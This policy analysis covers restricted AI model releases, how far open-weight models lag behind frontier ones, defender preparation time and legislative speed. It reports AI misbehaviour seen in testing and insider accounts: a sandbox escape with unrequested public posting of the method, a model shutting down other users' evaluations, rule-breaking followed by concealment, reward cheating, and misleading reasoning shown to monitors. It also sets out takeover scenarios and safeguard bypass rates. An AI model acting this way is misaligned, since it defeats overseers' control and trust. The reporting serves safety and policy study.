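This limits what a delay of 63 days could achieve. By convention, researchers give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a maintainer who heard of one on 22 May had until 20 August. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, well before then. After that, the defenders' head start depended on the model's safeguards, which blocked hacking requests, and on how soon other developers could match the model.

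Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details while the flaws remain open, since publishing them would help attackers. Mozilla's tenfold increase counts against his claim about Mythos, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

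After five months, the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public lists of findings with the company's claim that maintainers had fixed 421 of them. The main list had 82 entries with numbers from one standard catalogue of flaws and 77 with numbers from another. A shorter list for each catalogue had only 70 and 49 entries, respectively, and no combination came to 421. VulnCheck suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the lists and not reviewed them enough. Unannounced patches could explain part of the difference. Glasswing led to many repairs, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented, which would require knowing what attackers would have done with an earlier release.

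### Defenders and users left out

Many organisations that most needed help did not get it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, notes that the known partners were mostly large technology firms. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the systems that control power grids, water plants and factories, appeared to be missing. Their customers are slow to install patches for these systems. In a survey of 150 organisations that IAPS cites, only 15 per cent installed patches at least monthly. Staff shortages and the need to keep machines running prevented more frequent patching.

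*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) pointed out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities were in a similar position. Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access as a way to gain time, but say that it delays useful products, divides organisations into those with AI and those without, and makes a developer's claims harder to check. They also doubt that wider access would be enough. A water company cannot do much with a frontier model unless someone turns it into a tool that works on the company's old equipment and sends engineers to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme for this, modelled on the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

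Ordinary users had to wait, and the model they eventually got was also restricted. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions and acknowledges that the filters catch some harmless requests. The rate varies widely between users, since a novelist might never trigger the filters while most of a biologist's questions about work would have gone to the older model. Anthropic also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks.

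Some of these drawbacks have since eased. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to a later change in the biology filters that substantially reduced false alarms. On 6 October, Anthropic let defenders outside the original group apply to its programme for security professionals, at three levels of access.

### Risks before anyone outside has the model

Restricting outside access to a model does not control what it may do inside the company. Anthropic's staff observed a few dozen significant incidents while using early versions of Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher. It reached the open internet and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. On another occasion, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut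 down similar evaluations belonging to every other user.

Anthropic had expected some danger, so for the first time it kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick sets of tests. They found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals, and Anthropic let staff use it. The company later acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in monitored use afterwards. Much of that behaviour occurred during long working sessions on networked computers, which the tests could not imitate.

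Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case.

Anthropic changed the model's training in response and saw no clear cover-ups in the final version, but the incidents had already happened on the company's own computers.

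Waiting until just before release to test a model is riskier when the model helps to build its successor. Suppose staff start using a model in March to write training data, and it puts a subtle fault into some of that data. If testers discover this in June, just before the planned release, the company can cancel the release, but it may already have trained the next model on three months of data containing the fault. A good enough test before internal use could catch the problem in time. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses its strongest models heavily for coding and for generating data.

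Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise warn that rules focused on release don't address some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use of their models. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How far internal models are ahead

The clearest documented case is a model that Anthropic calls Model 2. In its August 2026 risk report, the company called it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks and said it had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but that the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before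 because its best task-based tests had saturated.

By November the gap seems to have grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. These models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

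Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

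Anonymous sources cannot tell readers how large the gap is, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Mills also reports a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would delay their general release indefinitely.

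### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published on the blog AI Futures Notes around late June 2026, argues that safety advocates may be doing harm by delaying the public release of models. Its author worries about a takeover by an AI with its own aims and a takeover by a small group of people who control an AI.

1. A company uses each new model internally before releasing it, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
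2. Once AI does all of this research, the goals of the model in charge of it will shape the goals of its successors. A model with bad goals would then be in a very strong position.
3. Blocking the release of a later, dangerous model would probably fail. That model might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape. The company would also be under pressure to release something so useful before its rivals did.
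4. A delay that applies only to public release leaves development and internal use going at full speed, so it widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has.
5. A wide gap is dangerous in itself. The public and governments cannot react to abilities they have not seen, power collects in a few companies, and outside researchers cannot use the best models for safety work.

The author concludes that companies and governments should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

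A simple calculation illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month on some scale of ability, and the public gets each model three months after staff do. Each newly released model is then three points behind the best internal one. If the company postpones a release by two months but keeps developing at the same speed, the gap grows to five points. If it also stops development for those two months, the gap stays at three. Faster progress also widens the gap. At two points a month, the original three-month wait leaves the public six points behind.

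The first and fourth steps fit what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Model 2. The second is a prediction about research that AI fully automates, and in April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not yet dramatically speeding up its research. METR's reviews, which relied partly on evidence from public use, give the fifth some support. The author thinks a limited release such as Glasswing misses most of that benefit, and would have preferred Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it.

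The main reason to disagree is the risk of misuse. In April, anyone with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview could have found thousands of unrepaired flaws, and repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's case for restricting access on the day of the announcement. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

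Eighteen days later it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough. It had some evidence, since outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for breaking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, the model released to the public in June had protection that had not existed in April.

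How much a delay helps against misuse depends on how quickly defenders can act. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for the makers of important software to use Mythos to find and patch flaws. Defence against biological weapons needs vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks, which take far longer to build. A short delay for a model with dangerous biological skills would therefore achieve little unless governments had started preparing well before.

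*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes much of this. It says that delaying the first models that could enable catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the risk in the short term. It might even be best to keep public models well behind for longer to give defenders the largest possible advantage, though this would be expensive and take discipline. The essay also acknowledges that public release lets competitors use a model for their own AI research or copy its abilities, which it calls "plausibly the biggest downside", and that a delayed release might be a first step towards slower development. It calls its recommendation tentative, and its author could easily change their mind.

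One answer to both concerns is to hold back only the dangerous abilities. Releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few partners came close to this. Most users got the new model's full ability in most sessions, so the gap narrowed for ordinary work, while hacking and most biology stayed restricted. The release did not affect Anthropic's own use of its models.

OpenAI went further with its model Astra by slowing development as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company announced it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking skills and would hold back both until it had the right safeguards, as its own rules required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept certain larger runs on hold for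 longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and again started with selected organisations. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say how much of this difference came from the extra weeks and how much from longer-running work on Astra's training, and smaller-scale development continued during part of the delay. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That wait would apply directly to internal use, regardless of when the public gets the model.

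## How soon others can match a new capability

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back Astra, they delayed only their own models, while other developers kept training theirs. Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the replication lag is over, and people can misuse the capability without facing the first company's filters and monitoring. Defenders have to do most of their preparation before then.

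### Measuring the lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give both the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open-weight one, and count the time between their release dates. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a comparison for hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

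AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones meant for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

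The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a lag of four months for hacking, but six for general ability, where GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year.

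These averages depend heavily on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken it with 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but only five counting from the day Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, which is how Epoch counts. Epoch also treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If it required a strictly higher score, its average for 2026 would be six months.

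The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in 2026, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Two later measurements cover hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index for these skills and found in October that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. On 8 December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was five months.

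| Evaluator and date | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
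| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four while AISI's hacking figure fell. Both trends can be right because they measure different abilities, and Chinese developers may have made faster progress in programming, on which hacking largely depends. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming and hacking when it came out. Epoch's first figure is also an average over almost three years, while its second covers only five months, so one late release could noticeably change it.

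The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. AISI and CAISI measure it at release, while Epoch averages over every day in the period. Barry's figure of six to seven months therefore can't show that the hacking gap widened after July, especially as the tests were different. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. There is good evidence that open-weight models follow within months, but not that the lag is steadily shrinking.

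### Why the true gap is larger

Developers of open-weight models seem to train harder for public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. It scored 42 per cent on that test, against 80 per cent for Mythos Preview. On a well-known public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93 per cent. Those questions were also too easy to separate the two models, so training for the test does not explain the whole contrast.

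The comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, which sometimes include the leading companies' best, because Epoch can only score models that outsiders have tested. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so a lag counted from the announcement is six weeks shorter than one counted from first internal use. A model that is never released, like Anthropic's Model 2, has no public date to count from.

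A larger true gap gives defenders more time only if the company that built the model warns them or shares it with them before announcing it. If the company uses the model secretly for six months first, the gap grows by six months, but a hospital's security team still learns about the danger on the day of the announcement.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

Each new frontier model tends to cost more to train than the last, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. Toner bases much of her argument on this difference. Policies aimed at the frontier only have to deal with the few companies that can afford the largest computing clusters. But if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, the number of people who can afford to train a model that has it grows every year.

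The cost falls as researchers find designs and training methods that learn as much from less computation. Chips also become cheaper for the same amount of work, and distillation saves a follower much of the effort of producing good examples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, and Epoch estimates that it used less than a tenth of the training computation. That ratio is rough because Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

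Suppose an ability costs C₀ to reach at first, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years it is

C(t) = C₀ / fᵗ

A developer with a budget of *B* can afford the ability once C(t) has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln f

In an invented example, the first model costs $100 million, and each year better algorithms cut the cost to a third and chips become 1.3 times as cost-effective. The cost then falls each year by a factor of f = 3 × 1.3 = 3.9, to about $26 million after one year and under $7 million after two. A developer with $20 million has to wait about 14 months. If it can halve its costs by training on the first model's outputs, the wait falls to eight months. If a government instead halves the developer's budget, for example by restricting its supply of chips, the wait grows to 20 months. The restriction adds a one-time delay of six months, and the cost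 keeps falling afterwards.

To match a new capability, a follower needs skilled staff and months to train the model, as well as money. People who only want to use an open-weight model need neither the staff nor the training time. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at advertised prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year. A group that cannot afford a data centre is therefore only somewhat further behind the frontier than one that can.

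### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. The buffer can start earlier if forecasting improves, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. Slowing the capability's spread also lengthens the buffer, and Toner supports modest delays, such as the custom of keeping frontier models closed at first and publishing open equivalents months or years later. Restricted access may also slow the spread, because outsiders can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

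The buffer is long enough if

W + R > D

where W is the warning people get before a closed model first shows the capability, R is the replication lag, and D is the time defenders need. If forecasters give three months' warning, the lag is five months and defenders need ten, they will be two months late. Two more months of either warning or lag would only just close the gap.

Defenders shouldn't plan around an average R, because if the lag is equally likely to be four months or eight, a defence that takes six months will be late half the time. R can also be close to zero. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. And a criminal may not need an open-weight model if a closed one has weak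 safeguards.

D also varies with the kind of defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides protective measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it once someone attempts it, and those that remedy the damage. An electricity company could support stricter checks on who gets access to hacking tools, repair its own software, and keep spare equipment and offline backups to restore power after an attack. Backups may take weeks and new control systems years, so a six-month buffer can be long enough for one measure and far too short for another. The quick measures are worth having even when the slow ones will be late.

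### Mythos Preview as a test

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. If AISI's range of four to seven months applied to it, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between 7 August and 7 November. AISI cautioned in July that its figures were not a prediction of this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat.

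| Open-weight model | Weights | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21% on a test of building attacks, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for late July | 32% on the same test |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, less so in others |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Comparable to the later Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks that took full control. Kimi K3 succeeded with none of them, while the best closed models succeeded with about 20.

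Evaluators disagreed about how close GLM-5.3 came to the leading models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview, including GLM-5.3, had "now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the results more cautiously. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leaders. If we count Barry's six to seven months back from August, GLM-5.3 was at the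 level of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the tests, since a model can be good at building an attack on a single flaw without being able to carry out a whole network break-in. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. But the dispute over GLM-5.3 changes the estimated lag by only three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in November, so an open-weight model had almost certainly reached Mythos Preview's level by then. The lag was between four and about seven months, which is consistent with AISI's range.

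### Whether software defenders had enough time

Mozilla, for one, had repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Volunteer-run software has fared much worse. Mythos Preview had probably found nearly 3,900 serious flaws by 22 May, and maintainers would have had to fix about 700 a month to patch them all by 7 November. After five months Anthropic counted 421 fixes, roughly a ninth of the total even if every one was for a serious flaw. Unannounced patches would raise that share, but hardly enough to close the gap.

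Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most attacks use known flaws that organisations haven't yet patched. Before installing an update, staff have to find time for a shutdown and often have to test the update in case it crashes something.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the change in the code shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox in under two days from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which may still be too slow. As The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains, the 90-day disclosure custom assumes that whoever reported a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it. That becomes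 less likely when many people can run a capable model.

So the replication lag gives defenders months to clear the existing backlog, but once it ends they may have only days to deal with each new flaw. The best use of those months may be to speed up repairs permanently, with automatic updates and fixes that stay private until they are ready to install. Software that is harder to attack also helps. The same researchers spent about as much on attacking Chrome as on Firefox and failed, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded.

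### Vaccines and protective equipment

Biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, almost eleven months later. Years of earlier research and huge public spending helped make this exceptionally fast. Another year passed before about half the world's population was fully vaccinated. If others could match a new capability within six months, and there was no earlier warning, even the first approval would come almost five months too late.

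The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because Mozilla can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, but work on a vaccine against a new virus can't start until the outbreak. Before then, governments can build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and pay for research on drugs that work against many viruses. Toner also suggests better systems for detecting outbreaks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't sell dangerous sequences to the wrong people.

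Protective equipment is easier, because a good mask works against most airborne diseases and governments can buy masks years in advance. They can't buy them quickly in an emergency, because manufacturers need time to add machines and find materials. In early 2020, many hospitals ran short within weeks. A stockpile also needs storage and regular replacement.

For biology, then, a longer W matters more than a longer R. Few of these measures depend on having the dangerous model, so work on them can begin as soon as the danger is foreseeable. In 2025, Toner thought the danger from models that help novices make known pathogens was already foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Governments that took this seriously have had well over a year to work on these measures, longer than any replication lag in the table.

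How soon open-weight models will match closed ones in biology is less certain. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Are a few months worth having?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an accelerating problem rather than a sudden disaster.

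Many critical flaws in widely used software then came to light and reported hacks rose, in what people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital services. These events don't prove that open-weight models caused the hacks, and the surge in disclosed flaws partly reflects defenders finding them.

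A quiet September is weak evidence about what would have happened if the weights had come out in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent four months repairing software with Mythos Preview's help. With an April release, attackers would have had the model before those flaws were fixed. Lambert may be right that society would have coped, but the test he proposed took place after defenders had already had the head start he was questioning.

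Others object that restriction keeps useful tools from defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted there, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are consistent with a short delay in which defenders get the model first. Z.ai did this on a small scale with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

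Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws but not a backlog of thousands. Whether a longer delay is justified depends on how much defenders get done in each extra month. Mozilla got a great deal done, but a water company with no one to install patches would gain little from another month unless somebody sent help.

Papadatos goes further and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have also proposed lasting limits on AI that could be misused, through tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. The case for lasting limits is clearest when D is very long or no adequate defence exists, because a delay of a few months can't satisfy the condition.

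Toner accepts the danger but thinks permanent limits would fail. She asks readers to imagine a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Limits on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the computing it needs gets cheaper. She does not apply this argument to the most advanced systems or to the risk of an AI takeover, where controls on large computing clusters could still work. She also does not promise that buffers will be enough if several threats arrive within a few years.

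As computation gets cheaper, limits on physical materials may hold where limits on model weights would not. A model can give someone the design of a virus, but that person still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, and suppliers can go on screening DNA orders after a capable open-weight model is on everyone's laptop. There is no similar checkpoint for attacks that use stolen passwords or unpatched servers, so software defenders depend more on how quickly they can make their own repairs.

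## How fast laws and regulators can act

Companies chose most of the delays described so far. Governments can require a delay, but legislators first need time to learn what a technology does and agree on rules, and the technology keeps spreading while they work.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the harmful ones, so much may depend on the technology that it is extremely hard to control. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control", according to Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy. His best-known sentence begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant,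 or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology widely and built it into their work.

Faster diffusion helps with the first half of the dilemma and makes the second half worse. Suppose people need K years to recognise a harm, legislators then need L years to make a law, and the technology becomes too entrenched to change cheaply after E years. The law comes in time if

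K + L < E

If people take four years to recognise a harm (K), legislators take three more to pass a law (L), and the technology takes twelve to become entrenched (E), the law arrives in year seven, five years before entrenchment. If the technology spreads four times as fast, K falls to one year and E to three, but legislators still need three years. The law then arrives in year four, one year after the technology is entrenched.

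But some harms don't become visible any sooner. Doctors who stop practising a skill may take years to lose it, no matter how many of them use AI. For harms like this, K stays the same while E falls.

AI also differs from the technologies Collingridge had in mind, because a developer can switch off a closed model in hours. Doing so disrupts customers who have come to depend on the model, but it isn't technically difficult. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily correct later, which is a reason to keep a new model closed at first.

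### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it took more than three years to become law. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). ChatGPT, which has no single intended use, came out 19 months after the proposal.

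National governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems when the European Parliament added detailed duties for the models behind them in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules that November.

| Date | Event | Full months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 19 |
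| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a political agreement | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of those models; original date for most high-risk rules | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Latest date for those high-risk rules under a 2025 proposal to postpone them | 79 |
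| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, under the same proposal | 87 |

The duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the power to fine developers took effect after 44 months. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay therefore continued after the law was passed, because other bodies still had to work out what its general words meant in practice.

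California was faster, at least on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added most of its rules for frontier developers in July. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction and almost 23 months after the introduction of SB 1047.

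New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 22 months after its introduction.

Both state laws are much narrower than the EU's. They mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so regulators did not have to write technical standards first. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that states were still legislating in this area.

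### How many models arrive while a law is in progress

Between 24 November 2025 and 9 November 2026, Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with at least four stronger models (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2), an average of at least one every 88 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to Astra in just under 13 months, with at least GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between, an average of at least one every 98 days. A leading developer therefore announces a stronger model about every three months. At that rate, it would announce 13 stronger models while the EU turned a proposal into law, and four while California did the same.

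In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, who don't need a new law for every model. A duty to report serious incidents applies to Fable 5 and its successors. Rules become outdated faster when they contain technical details. For example, the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply by default to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training methods improve, a model below that threshold may become as dangerous as one above it. The EU partly solved this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

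### The executive order of 2 June

In 2026, the US government used several policy tools that took weeks or even hours. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead, as Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reported. He signed a weaker version twelve days later.

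The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

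This review therefore comes before restricted access as well as general release. If Anthropic had used such a scheme for Mythos Preview, officials could have had the model a month before the first outside partner. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but not for a long trial with human participants. The order covers only hacking, so it provides no such review for biological weapons or misalignment.

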